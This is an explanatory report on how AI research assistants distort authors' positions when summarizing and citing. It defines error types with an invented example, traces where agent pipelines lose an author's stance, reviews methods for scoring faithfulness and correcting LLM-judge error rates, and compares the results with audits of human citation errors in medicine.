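# How AI research assistants distort authors' positions when they summarize and cite

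## What it means to distort an author's position

An AI research assistant is a program built around a large language model, which is software trained on a vast amount of text to generate text. The assistant searches for documents relevant to a user's question and writes an answer with citations. OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit all work roughly this way, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes such systems as converging on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

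Readers who see a citation in an AI assistant's answer usually assume that the cited author agrees with the sentence. That can be false even when the paper exists and covers the right subject. The author may have argued the opposite, or mentioned the claim only to reject it. An author's *stance* is their position on a claim (for, against or undecided), including its strength and limits. *Stance distortion* is any change in that position between the source and a summary or sentence that cites it.

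The rest of this report is about how often AI research assistants distort an author's stance, and whether the known causes of human citation error predict when they do. The second question arises because people misreport their sources too. Medical researchers call it a *quotation error* when a reference does not support the statement that cites it, with or without quotation marks. Baethge and Jergas (2025) put the rate at 16.9% in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*. Some of the suspected causes have an obvious counterpart in software. For example, a scholar who cites a paper without reading it resembles a program that has retrieved only a search snippet. Other suspected causes, such as attachment to a favourite theory, have no obvious counterpart.

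### Five ways to get an author wrong

Suppose that a researcher named Pell publishes a study of homework. Pell and her study are fictional. The passage that matters has four sentences:

> Most head teachers believe that daily homework raises marks, because it teaches children discipline. In the eleven primary schools we followed, pupils with daily homework did no better in the year's tests than pupils with none. We see no case for it below the age of eleven. In secondary schools it may help a little, though our sample there was small.

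Pell reports a popular claim, rejects it for primary pupils and leans faintly towards it for older ones. On discipline she takes no position at all. A student asks an assistant whether homework works, and the answer contains one of these sentences:

| Error | Definition | Faulty sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | The source opposes a claim and the summary presents it as support, or the reverse | "Pell found that daily homework raises marks in primary school." |
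| Flattening | The source takes a side and the summary presents it as neutral, balanced or mere background | "Pell studied daily homework and test results in primary schools." |
| Certainty inflation | The summary states a claim more confidently than the source does | "Pell found that daily homework helps secondary pupils a little." |
| Overgeneralization | The summary applies a finding to more people, times or conditions than the source does | "Pell found that daily homework does nothing for pupils' marks." |
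| View misattribution | The summary credits the author with a view the author only reports | "Pell argues that homework teaches children discipline." |

A single word often determines how certain a claim is or how widely it applies. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives the example of "may acquire" and "will acquire" in a financial report. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, describe a paper that linked fathers' conversations about weight to dieting among adolescents. The public report described the fathers as "parents" and the adolescents as "kids". It also turned a correlation into a cause, while adding a "could" that made it sound more cautious than the paper. A hedge in a summary therefore doesn't prove that the summary is faithful, because the hedge has to apply to the same claim the author hedged.

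View misattribution often produces an inversion, because authors often state a view in order to attack it. If the assistant had written "Pell argues that daily homework raises marks", both labels would apply. Something close to this happened to Franke and Kaul, two critics of the Hawthorne effect (the idea that people change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them). Their 1978 article quoted an earlier description of the effect and then listed scholars who had found the concept wrong or misleading. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) found that most of the later citations it traced presented the article as affirming the effect. Language models can also leave out whose view they are reporting. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which examined answers to questions about documents, calls this "attribution drift". In one example, a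 senator's opinion at a hearing became an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok.

Flattening is the hardest of the five to catch, because the faulty sentence may be entirely true. In *Understanding before verifying*, by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), three experts sorted 1,444 citations into six categories: unrelated, peripheral, misreported, contradicted, partially supported and accurate. The inverted sentence about Pell would count as contradicted, a major error. Overgeneralized and overstated claims fall under "partially supported", the only category graded as a minor error. The flattened sentence would count as accurate, since Pell did study homework and test results in primary schools. That verdict is right for someone checking whether a reference backs a statement, but the student still doesn't know what Pell concluded.

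Stance is easy to confuse with a citing author's attitude toward the work cited. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify that attitude by sorting citing sentences into supporting, contrasting and mentioning, according to whether the citing paper aligns itself with the cited work, disputes or improves on it, or refers to it as background. A critic's sentence such as "Pell's secondary sample was too small to settle anything" would count as contrasting, but it represents Pell fairly. When a model replaces criticism with neutral mention or endorsement, the change resembles flattening or inversion, but it alters the position of the citing author.

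### Where a position can disappear

The simplest assistants retrieve text once and answer from it. A *deep research agent* plans its searches, reads sources over many steps and writes a cited report. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into planning queries, acquiring information, managing a working memory and generating the answer. Managing the memory includes pruning earlier findings to keep the material manageable. The agent can drop Pell's qualifications each time it passes material from one stage to the next.

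*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) formalizes a design in which a search returns a title, an address and a snippet for each result, and fetching the page is a separate action. An agent that doesn't fetch the page may see only Pell's first sentence, which states the popular belief she rejects. The wording of the search also matters. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, Câmara, Slot and Zavrel (2026) describe a system in which a coordinating agent writes both the search query and a short note on what information to extract. A note asking for evidence that homework helps would steer the extraction towards Pell's first and last sentences and away from the two in the middle.

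The assistant may retrieve an abstract or the full text. An abstract of Pell's paper might keep "may help a little" but leave out the small sample. *SemanticCite* (2025) lists caveats about method, discussions of limitations and contradictory findings among the things in full papers that a narrower check can miss.

Large systems split the reading among several agents. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied open-source systems in which a "searcher" compresses the retrieved pages, a "researcher" writes notes from the compressed material and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. They compare the process to a game of telephone. One of their error types is a snippet that lost necessary context when an agent cut it out of its document, as would happen if an agent passed on only Pell's opening sentence. Combining documents looks riskier than shortening one.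 In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of single-document snippets had errors, against 62.0% of sentences summarizing all the results of a query, though the second figure also counts lost citations. Two of the systems also use smaller models near the sources and their strongest model at the end. In MS-Agent, GPT-5 nano compresses the pages and the full GPT-5 assembles the report, so the stronger model cannot restore a phrase like "did no better" if it was dropped earlier.

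The purpose of Anthropic's research system is compression. Several subagents explore in parallel and condense what they find for a lead agent. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's 2025 account of the system: "The essence of search is compression."

**Writing.** In the system of Câmara and colleagues, an aggregator merges the extracted snippets into a mini-report for each task, and a writer composes the final text from the mini-reports. The aggregator is supposed to remove duplicates, reconcile or expose conflicts and discard weak evidence. These steps are sensible, but they can distort Pell's position. The aggregator may discard her tentative remark about secondary schools, which is weak evidence by her own account. If three other studies strongly favor homework, it may reduce her rejection to "findings on homework vary". It can also merge snippets wrongly and attach her firm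 tone about primary schools to her guess about secondary schools.

Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Among the approaches that use outside documents, 58% retrieve sources before writing and 18% write first and look for sources afterwards. In most of the rest, the user supplies the document. Writing first carries more risk of distorting an author's position, because a model can produce "daily homework raises marks" from its training and then search for a match. Pell's first sentence matches almost perfectly, though she rejects that claim in the same paragraph. Citations are also often too coarse to show the difference. In 43% of the studies they point to a whole document and in 40% to a paragraph, which in Pell's case would contain both the claim and her rejection of it.

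Some systems give this last job to a dedicated component. Anthropic's system has a citation subagent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. Câmara and colleagues instead tag each snippet with an identifier derived from its web address and carry the tag through to the bibliography. The tag records where a piece of text came from, but not whether the author agreed with it.

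### Failures of a different kind

Inventing a reference is a separate problem from distorting an author's position. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) defines *bibliographic integrity* as whether an entry's title, authors, venue, year and identifiers correspond to a real publication. Software can check much of this without interpreting the paper. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten models and agents and found that 3–13% had apparently never existed. When three models used a checking tool, the share of dead links fell to under 1%. All five faulty sentences about Pell would pass a link check, since the link to her paper works.

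*Citation support* means that the source backs the sentence citing it. A real paper can fail to support a sentence simply because it is irrelevant. Baethge and Jergas recount an old example in which authors stated that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. Those sources contained no position on the claim, so the citation could not distort one. In contrast, Pell's paper fully supports the flattened sentence about her, but that sentence leaves out her position. A high rate of citation support therefore does not by itself show that an assistant represents authors fairly.

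A summary can be wrong without distorting the author's position, because the source itself may be wrong. If Pell had miscounted her pupils, a faithful summary would repeat her mistake, and the fault would lie with Pell or with whoever chose to rely on her. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) points out that language models have no access to retraction status as they write, so they cite a paper withdrawn for fabrication as readily as any other. That is a serious defect in a research tool, but it doesn't misrepresent any author's view. Conversely, a model that "corrected" Pell to fit the consensus might tell the student something true about homework but false about Pell.

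### When leaving something out is a distortion

Every summary omits things, but an omission distorts the author's position when it would give a reader a different idea of the author's side, confidence or limits on the claim at issue than the source supports. A summary can leave out Pell's eleven schools and, usually, her whole fourth sentence. "Pell found no benefit from daily homework in primary schools" omits everything about older pupils, but a reader still learns what she rejected and for whom. Without "in primary schools", the sentence would overgeneralize. If the student had asked about a fifteen-year-old, even the full sentence would wrongly suggest that Pell opposes homework at that age too, and the summary would need to include her hedge.

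A summary can distort an author's position even when it copies the author's own words. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) examined summaries made entirely of text taken from the source and found that selection alone can mislead. One summary could leave readers believing that football players and professional wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest. Pell's first sentence, copied exactly but on its own, would similarly mislead readers about homework.

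How much an omission matters depends on what the reader needs. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines an automated judge that compares medical notes with transcripts of consultations. Under the judge's original instructions, information missing from the note did not count as an error. An alternative wording made the judge flag a missing item if it was clinically significant and material to the patient's care. Under the original rule, a summary consisting only of "Pell notes that most head teachers believe in homework" would pass. Lawyers may need more than the stance test requires. In *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on judicial work, an expert faulted a summary that gave a court's holding correctly but left out the reasoning and the fact that the plaintiff's filing remained valid. Omitting the reasoning doesn't change the court's position, but the point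 about the filing is closer to a limit on what the court decided.

The test is harder to apply when an author argues both sides before concluding. Suppose Pell writes an essay with three pages on the best case for homework, three on the case against, and a final page coming down against it. A summary that gives each side equal space and stops there is a flattening, even if every sentence is accurate. "Pell argues that homework builds routine" is a view misattribution, even though Pell wrote that argument herself and wasn't reporting someone else's. An assistant can cite her for the argument if the wording doesn't imply that she accepts it, as in "Pell sets out the case for homework before rejecting it." If she never reached a conclusion, the even-handed summary would be faithful, and assigning her a side would distort her position. Some sources remain ambiguous even after careful reading.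 *MyCites*, a proposal for reporting inaccurate citations, describes an audit in ecology in which 11.1% of citations relied on an article that was open to other interpretations, including the opposite one. An assistant's choice between two defensible readings should not count as an inversion.

A summary of a review can confuse the reviewer's own position with the findings the review reports. Suppose Adeyemi reviews Pell's study along with thirty others. "Adeyemi reports that Pell found no benefit in primary schools" is faithful whatever Adeyemi thinks, but "Adeyemi shows that homework has no benefit in primary schools" is faithful only if the review endorses the finding for primary schools generally. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a method for measuring exaggeration in science, makes a similar separation by collecting authors' own central claims and excluding background and references to prior work.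 It gives the classifying models the whole abstract and introduction along with each sentence. This context helps with sentences like Pell's first, whose wording doesn't reveal that she is about to disagree.

Many auditors count citing a review for someone else's finding as an error in itself, partly because the reader will not find the original claim there. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* treats it separately, as a "source error" that may involve no factual inaccuracy, and that is the better treatment when the question is whether an author's stance has been distorted. A greater danger is *secondhand citing*, which means relying on another work's account of a source, as when an assistant reads only Adeyemi's review but cites Pell. If Adeyemi has already changed Pell's "may" to "does", the assistant can summarize the review accurately and still misstate Pell, and a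 student who follows the citation will find no sign of where the change occurred.

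## How a summary or citation is scored against its source

To measure how often assistants distort authors, researchers compare the assistant's sentence with the source and judge whether the two agree. They have several methods for doing this, but designed most of them for other questions, such as whether a reference is sound or whether a model invents facts. An error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers scored the texts. Under several of the methods below, a summary that hides what Pell concluded would get a perfect score.

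### Human coding

In the oldest method, people read both texts and assign a code from a written codebook. Medical auditors usually grade errors by severity. According to Baethge and Jergas, the definitions vary, but a *major* error usually means the citing statement seriously misrepresents the source, and a *minor* error is an inconsistency too small to contradict the claim. In one early audit, an article cited a source for "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

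Psychologists have a similar scheme that codes a citation as 0 (accurate), 1 (somewhat accurate) or 2 (inaccurate). *Additional Examples of Citation Coding Procedures Taken from Target Articles*, a supplement to an audit of psychology articles, sets each claim beside a passage from the cited work and gives a reason for the code. One article called joint replacement a risk factor for chronic opioid use. The cited study had found the problem mainly in patients who took opioids before surgery, so the claim got a 1 for omitting that qualifier. Another article cited a study as evidence that community connectedness is linked to lower depression and anxiety. That claim got a 2 because the study's full statistical model found no such link.

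This codebook gives a flattened sentence a 0 and lists overgeneralization under its own heading in code 1. Code 2 covers inversion, but it also covers any claim that the source never examined, such as a statement about offline bullying that cites a study of cyberbullying, so the number of 2s can't be read as the number of inversions.

The error rate also depends on what auditors count. Dividing errors by references instead of by citing statements inflates the rate, because articles cite the same reference 1.56 times on average in the 14 studies where Baethge and Jergas could calculate it. Many auditors record only the first error in a statement, which lowers the rate. Five studies that counted every error found 1.15 errors per faulty statement.

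Trained coders agree fairly well. The usual measure is *kappa*, which is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Seven of the 46 medical studies reported it, with an average of 0.73 and a range from 0.61 to 0.96. Agreement may be lower for minor errors than for major ones, which is a problem here because overgeneralization and certainty inflation usually count as minor.

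### Support checks and the missing conclusion

Human coding is slow, so developers automate it with *entailment* models, which decide whether one text follows from another. The checker splits a summary into sentences or smaller "atomic facts", compares each with the source and labels it supported, partly supported or unsupported. The summary's score is typically the share of its facts that the source supports:

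$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{supported facts in the summary}}{\text{all facts in the summary}}$$

A good checker should mark a sentence that reverses the source's position as unsupported. Overgeneralized and overconfident sentences should go in the middle category, though that category mixes many kinds of problems. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) sorts sentences without a clear yes-or-no verdict into types, including those that omit important qualifications and those that merge separate pieces of information.

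A missing conclusion leaves no trace in this score, because both halves of the fraction count only what the summary contains. Take this summary of Pell:

> Most head teachers believe that daily homework raises marks. Pell followed pupils in eleven primary schools. She also studied secondary schools, though her sample there was small.

The source supports all three sentences, so the summary scores 100%. But a reader would not learn from it that Pell rejects homework for young children, and might well guess the opposite.

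Measuring coverage as well, meaning the share of the source's facts that reappear in the summary, can make the scoring worse. Suppose a checker finds six facts in Pell's passage. Two are main facts: homework made no difference to primary pupils' results, and Pell sees no case for it below age eleven. Four are supporting facts: the head teachers' belief, the eleven schools, the possible small benefit for older pupils and the small sample. The flattened summary covers three of the six, or 50%. The sentence "Pell found no benefit from daily homework in primary schools and sees no case for it there" is a much better summary but covers only two, or 33%.

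*Preserving What Matters* (2026) addresses this by tagging facts as main or supporting. Its Fact Preservation Score is

$$\text{FPS} = K_{\text{main}}\,(1-K_{\text{supporting}})$$

where each *K* is the share of facts of that kind that the summary keeps. The flattened summary now scores 0 and the good one scores 1. The result depends on who decides what is main, however, and the formula penalizes every supporting fact. If the good summary added that homework may help older pupils a little, its score would drop to 0.75, even though it would represent Pell more fully.

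Real summaries show the same gap between support and balance. For *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) had two Claude models, Sonnet and the smaller Haiku, summarize two European Parliament debates. They mapped the arguments for and against each provision, once from the debate and once from the summary. Each provision starts with a strength of 0.5, and arguments raise it towards 1 or lower it towards 0. *Balance-consistency* is the share of provisions that end up on the same side of 0.5 in both maps. The summaries scored 0.19 to 0.53 on balance-consistency and 0.56 to 0.69 on an entailment check. In the first debate, Haiku's summary scored higher than Sonnet's on the entailment check (0.69 against 0.60) but kept the balance on fewer provisions.

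The balance figures probably make the summaries look worse than they were. Many provisions had a strength very close to 0.5 in the debate, so a tiny shift could count as a failure. One provision on regulation went from 0.47 in the debate to 0.54 in Sonnet's summary, which counts as a failure even though the summary included plenty of opposition. The maps are another possible source of error, because Haiku built them and it matched human labels on only 68% of argument pairs. But Haiku's own summary was clearly unbalanced on the same provision. It kept three arguments for and one against, and raised the provision's strength to 0.89.

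Checking facts separately can also miss a false impression created by their arrangement. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built 1,303 test cases from stories and television plots. They kept the events in each summary but changed their order, so that the text implied false causes. They then measured how often each checker would score an honest text above a misleading one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. FactScore, which checks atomic facts, reached 50.5%. Two versions of SummaC and AlignScore, which check sentences, reached between 51.6% and 56.6%. GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text at once, did best with 64.2%. It is a small model from 2024, and a current one may do much better. A stronger model would not fix the fact-by-fact method, because checking each fact alone leaves out the order of events.

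*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that splitting a text into true pieces may lose what the text implies. A judge can instead assess the selection as a whole. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions among AI agents, the judge gets all the facts from a news article and a subset of them, and decides whether the subset could significantly mislead a reader. A judge applying this test would catch the flattened summary of Pell, provided it recognizes that her second and third sentences are the ones that matter.

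### Labels for the citing author's attitude

Citation-intent labels sort citing sentences into supporting, contrasting and mentioning. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu and colleagues gave their judge the citing sentence, the sentences around it, the section heading and the title of the citing paper, but not the cited paper itself. The labels therefore cannot reveal any of the five errors on their own. "Pell shows that daily homework raises marks" would count as supporting if the citing author builds on it, whatever Pell wrote. The labels become useful when a model rewrites a human's citing sentence, because a change of label then suggests a change of attitude.

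Three people labelled 90 of the sentences to check the judge. Gemini 3 Flash, the main judge, matched their majority label on 73% of the sentences (kappa 0.60), and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the second judge, on 60% (kappa 0.39). Nearly all disagreements between the two models involved the "mentioning" label. Liu and colleagues consider this harmless because their main claims concern supporting and contrasting citations. But it would be a serious problem for anyone using these labels to study flattening, which is a shift from taking a side to mere mention.

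The three annotators also labelled GPT-5.1's replacements for the same sentences. The share of contrasting citations fell from 26% to 18% by their majority vote, and from 35% to 19% by Gemini's labels. Gemini's labels showed the same direction of change but a drop twice as large, on a sample of only 77 sentences, so its estimates of size need more caution than its estimates of direction.

### A score for how much the information changed

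Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, wanted to compare citing sentences with their sources on a scale that human coders could never manage. They used an existing model that rates two scientific sentences from 1, for completely different claims, to 5, for identical ones. The difficulty is that authors normally cite a whole paper, so nobody knows which sentence they had in mind. Chen and colleagues compared the citing sentence *c* with every sentence *s* in the paper's set *S* of results and conclusions, and kept the best score:

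$$F(c)=\max_{s\in S} f(c,s)$$

This gives the citing author the benefit of the doubt, so the researchers call it an upper bound. They analyzed only background citations that cite a single source in brackets at the end of a sentence, which gave them about 13 million pairs. Most scores were close to 3.5.

The bound only holds for the sentences that reach the comparison. A classifier first selects the results and conclusions, about 30% of the text, and if it discards the sentence that the author meant, a faithful citation can get a low score. A high score doesn't prove that a citation is faithful either. One of the paper's own examples of a good match scored 4.147 even though it turned an association into possible prevention. It cites a study for the statement that exposing a fetus to music and speech "might prevent" autistic traits, but the study reported that exposure was "associated with"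 fewer autistic-like behaviours.

The score also doesn't show how a citation differs from its source. A 3 could mean that the citing author left out a qualification, merged two findings or wrote about a neighbouring topic. The score is therefore useful for comparing millions of citations by field or age, but not for counting how many reverse the source's claim.

### Comparing certainty

For certainty inflation there is a more specific instrument. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, define the difference in certainty between an original text and a model's version as

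$$\delta = c(\text{version}) - c(\text{original})$$

where *c* is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1. A positive difference means that the model made the claim firmer. The *distortion rate* for a collection of *N* pairs is the share in which certainty moved at all:

$$\text{CD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\delta_i\neq 0]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Counting only positive differences gives the inflation rate, and counting only negative ones gives the deflation rate. If three of ten summaries sound firmer than their sources and one sounds weaker, the inflation rate is 30%, the deflation rate is 10%, and the total distortion rate is 40%.

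Measuring *c* directly proved hard because earlier models that rated one text at a time gave nearly everything a high score, making it difficult to distinguish moderate from great certainty. Belem and colleagues therefore estimate the difference by comparing the two texts. They give both to GPT-5.4 mini without identifying the original, and the model chooses one of five options, from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If the answers agree on direction but differ in strength, the milder one is used. If they point in opposite directions, the pair counts as a tie. The result is a whole number from −2 to 2. For Pell, "helps a little" against "may help a little" should score 1 or 2.

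People disagree a great deal about certainty. Belem and colleagues collected judgments of 240 pairs from 129 people, and *Krippendorff's alpha*, an agreement measure for groups of raters on which 0 again means chance, was only about 0.25. With so little agreement, it makes no sense to ask whether the judge is right about a particular pair, so the researchers measured how well it tracks the consensus. They used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau to compare each person's ratings with the average of everybody else's. The mean correlation was 0.34, and the judge's correlation with the consensus was 0.47. (These correlations can't be compared with the kappas above.) The judge is a better guide to the typical reader than one randomly chosen person would be, but it is much more useful for averages over hundreds of pairs than for a verdict on one summary.

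Raters seem to agree least when there is no difference in certainty to find. Three of the researchers labelled 150 constructed pairs. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.74 for pairs in which a model was used to raise or lower the certainty, but only 0.22 for pairs meant to be equal. Since the distortion rate counts every departure from zero, some of it may be noise. The gap between inflation and deflation is probably more reliable, because random errors should occur in both directions.

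The comparison also assumes that both texts make the same claim. "Homework raised marks" is as firm as "homework did not raise marks", so an inversion can score 0. For whole documents, Belem and colleagues first match each claim in the source to its counterpart in the output. A conclusion that the summary drops has no counterpart, so the score again fails to detect flattening. Belem and colleagues have not yet validated the document version against human readers.

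### Measuring stance directly

None of these methods asks the plain question of which side the author is on and which side the summary puts them on. Answering it takes two labels and a table. The auditor fixes a claim, such as "daily homework raises marks in primary school", and labels the source as for, against or undecided. Someone who hasn't seen the source then labels the summary on the same claim. A summary that doesn't reveal any position counts as neutral. The following figures, for 200 sources, are invented:

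| Author's stance | Summary: for | Summary: neutral | Summary: against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 76 | 12 | 2 | 90 |
| Against | 4 | 15 | 41 | 60 |
| Undecided | 5 | 43 | 2 | 50 |

In this table 150 authors take a side. The summaries reverse the positions of 2 + 4 of them, for an inversion rate of 6/150, or 4%. They neutralize the positions of 12 + 15, for a flattening rate of 27/150, or 18%. Both denominators exclude undecided authors, because a summary can't reverse or neutralize a position that an author never took. Including them would lower the inversion rate to 3%. The summaries flatten 25% of the claim's opponents but 13% of its supporters, a difference that is not visible in the combined rate. They also assign a side to 7 of the 50 undecided authors, shown in the bottom row.

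The auditor's choice of claim matters as much as the labels. Pell's paper could supply three different rows, depending on whether the claim is about primary pupils, older pupils or discipline. If it were about discipline, a summary that attributes the head teachers' view to Pell would appear as a move from "undecided" to "for". The table cannot show overgeneralization, and it shows changes of strength only if the auditor uses finer categories.

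Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, have built such a table with five categories, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A model receives a debating proposition and an assigned stance and writes a short argument. A fresh call to the same model reads the argument and picks the stance it expresses. Repeating this gives a *transition matrix*, in which the entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that stance *i* comes back as stance *j*. The *stance preservation rate* is the average of the diagonal, where nothing changed:

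$$\text{SPR}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}T_{ii}$$

They average this over 112 propositions. Among the off-diagonal entries, their "flipping" corresponds to inversion and their "moderation to neutral" to flattening. A move from "agree" to "agree strongly" is polarization. The rate gives every starting stance equal weight, which suits an experiment but would be misleading for a literature in which most authors agree.

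The procedure starts from stances the researchers assigned, so it doesn't test whether a model can represent something an author actually wrote. It also doesn't distinguish bad writing from bad reading. To separate them, nine people labelled 100 arguments about one proposition, that AI should be abandoned. Individual annotators matched the majority label 74.3% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched it 47.2% of the time. The annotators had a small advantage because their own votes counted toward the majority, but that can't explain a gap this large. Among other errors, the model consistently read plain disagreement as strong disagreement.

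When a model labels both the source and the summary, its mistakes can make a faithful summary look distorted. If it reads each text correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, both labels will be right only 81% of the time, even when every summary is perfect. An auditor can estimate how often faithful summaries look distorted by running the same labeller on summaries that people have already checked for faithfulness.

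There appears to be no established benchmark for stance preservation yet. Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2026) say in *AutoJourn* that none exists for summaries of several perspectives, so they used an LLM judge and a commercial readability score to evaluate their own news system. Liu and colleagues propose the stance preservation rate as a benchmark, but their paper dates only from October 2026. A benchmark for research assistants would have to start with published papers in which human readers had labelled the authors' positions.

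### When the error is rare

Even a good judge gives misleading counts when the error is rare. Suppose 2% of summaries invert their source, and a judge has a *sensitivity* of 90% (it flags 90% of inversions) and a *specificity* of 95% (it clears 95% of the other summaries). Of 1,000 summaries, 20 are inverted, and the judge flags 18 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49. In total it flags 67 summaries, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Only 18 of those 67 flags, about 27%, are correct.

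If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, they can correct the total. Write θ for the true rate, *p* for the flagged rate, and *Se* and *Sp* for sensitivity and specificity. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flagged cases are the real errors that the judge catches plus its false alarms:

$$p = Se\cdot\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

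$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

In the example, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%, the true rate. The correction recovers the rate but doesn't identify which 18 of the 67 flags are correct. A person has to read all 67 to find them, and still won't find the two inversions that the judge missed.

In practice the auditor has to estimate *Se* and *Sp* from a *calibration set*, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. They define θ as the share of correct answers, but the formula works equally well for the share of inversions:

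$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of summaries the judge scored, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of inverted and other summaries in the calibration set. With *n* = 1,000 and 100 calibration examples of each kind, the 95% interval around the 2% estimate runs from 0 to about 7%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so extra calibration work should go into summaries that are *not* inverted. Lee and colleagues offer a procedure for dividing the work this way.

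The same arithmetic suggests that a judge may not be worth using here. To estimate the rate to within one percentage point, the auditor would need roughly 2,500 non-inverted calibration examples, even with an unlimited supply of judged summaries. People could reach the same precision without the judge by labelling about 750 randomly chosen summaries. For an error this rare, the judge saves labour only if its specificity is well above 95%, or if the auditor mainly wants a shortlist of suspicious cases.

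With a small calibration set, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a film catalogue where the specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points to the denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which approaches zero as the judge's performance approaches chance, so that small errors in the inputs become large errors in the corrected rate.

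A judge can also miss most errors, which makes the error rate look too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on AI agents that handle transactions, considers a judge that catches about 20% of errors. If that judge flagged 10% of cases and never raised a false alarm, the true error rate would be about 50%. If it flagged nothing, the auditor would have learned almost nothing. A report that an LLM judge found no inversions is therefore worth little unless it also includes how many known inversions the judge caught.

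The correction also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the new material as on the calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. On labelled pairs, the judge had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. None of those pairs came from two human reviewers, but the study applied the same rates to pairs that did, and it describes this as an untested assumption. An auditor who calibrates a judge on one assistant's summaries and then uses it to rank several assistants makes the same assumption. A difference between the assistants' scores could then come from differences in the judge's accuracy on their summaries.

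## What audits and citation histories show about human authors

One baseline for judging an AI assistant's error rate is how often human authors make the same mistakes. The best evidence comes from medicine, where auditors have checked citations against their sources since the 1980s. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 of these audits, covering 32,074 citations, and found an overall error rate of 16.9%. Major errors affected 8.0% of citations and minor errors 7.8%, while 5.3% were *secondary quotations*, such as citing a review for a finding that someone else made. These figures add up to more than the total because different audits reported different categories, and some counted secondary quotations as minor errors.

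Baethge and Jergas found no trend in the error rate among audited citations dating from 1984 to 2022. It was only slightly lower in journals with higher impact factors. Few of the errors seem trivial, since in an earlier audit by Baethge, 21% of the faulty citations were highly important to the citing article's message, 74% were of intermediate importance and 5% were negligible.

### Why the rates differ so much

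Error rates vary widely between audits. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reviewed 28 audits and found rates from 6.7% to 83%. Errors may really be more common in some fields and journals than in others, but the method of counting also makes a large difference.

The average error rate fell from 25.4% in the 2015 review to 16.9% in the newer one because the two reviews counted errors differently. The earlier review mostly counted errors per reference, which inflates the rate, while the newer one counts them per citing statement. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the earlier review's 28 audits per citing statement, the rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%.

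The new figure may be somewhat too low. For 22 audits that didn't report the number of citing statements, Baethge and Jergas estimated it by multiplying the number of references by 1.56. Those audits had an average error rate of 12.7%, against 21.5% for the rest. Without the multiplication, their average would be about 20%, close to the others. Some of these auditors may have checked only one statement per reference, in which case the multiplication lowered a correct rate. The true rate in medicine may therefore be nearer to one in five than one in six.

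The measured error rate also depends on the definitions used. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* excludes secondary quotations and calculates an error rate of 14.5% from 15 studies. It classifies about two thirds of those errors as major. In one major error, an article stated that its subjects' blood lead levels were below those usually associated with kidney failure. The source, a study of rats, had found that kidney failure persisted after lead levels returned to normal. In one minor error, an article reported no link between blood retinol and cancer, citing a study that had looked only at breast cancer.

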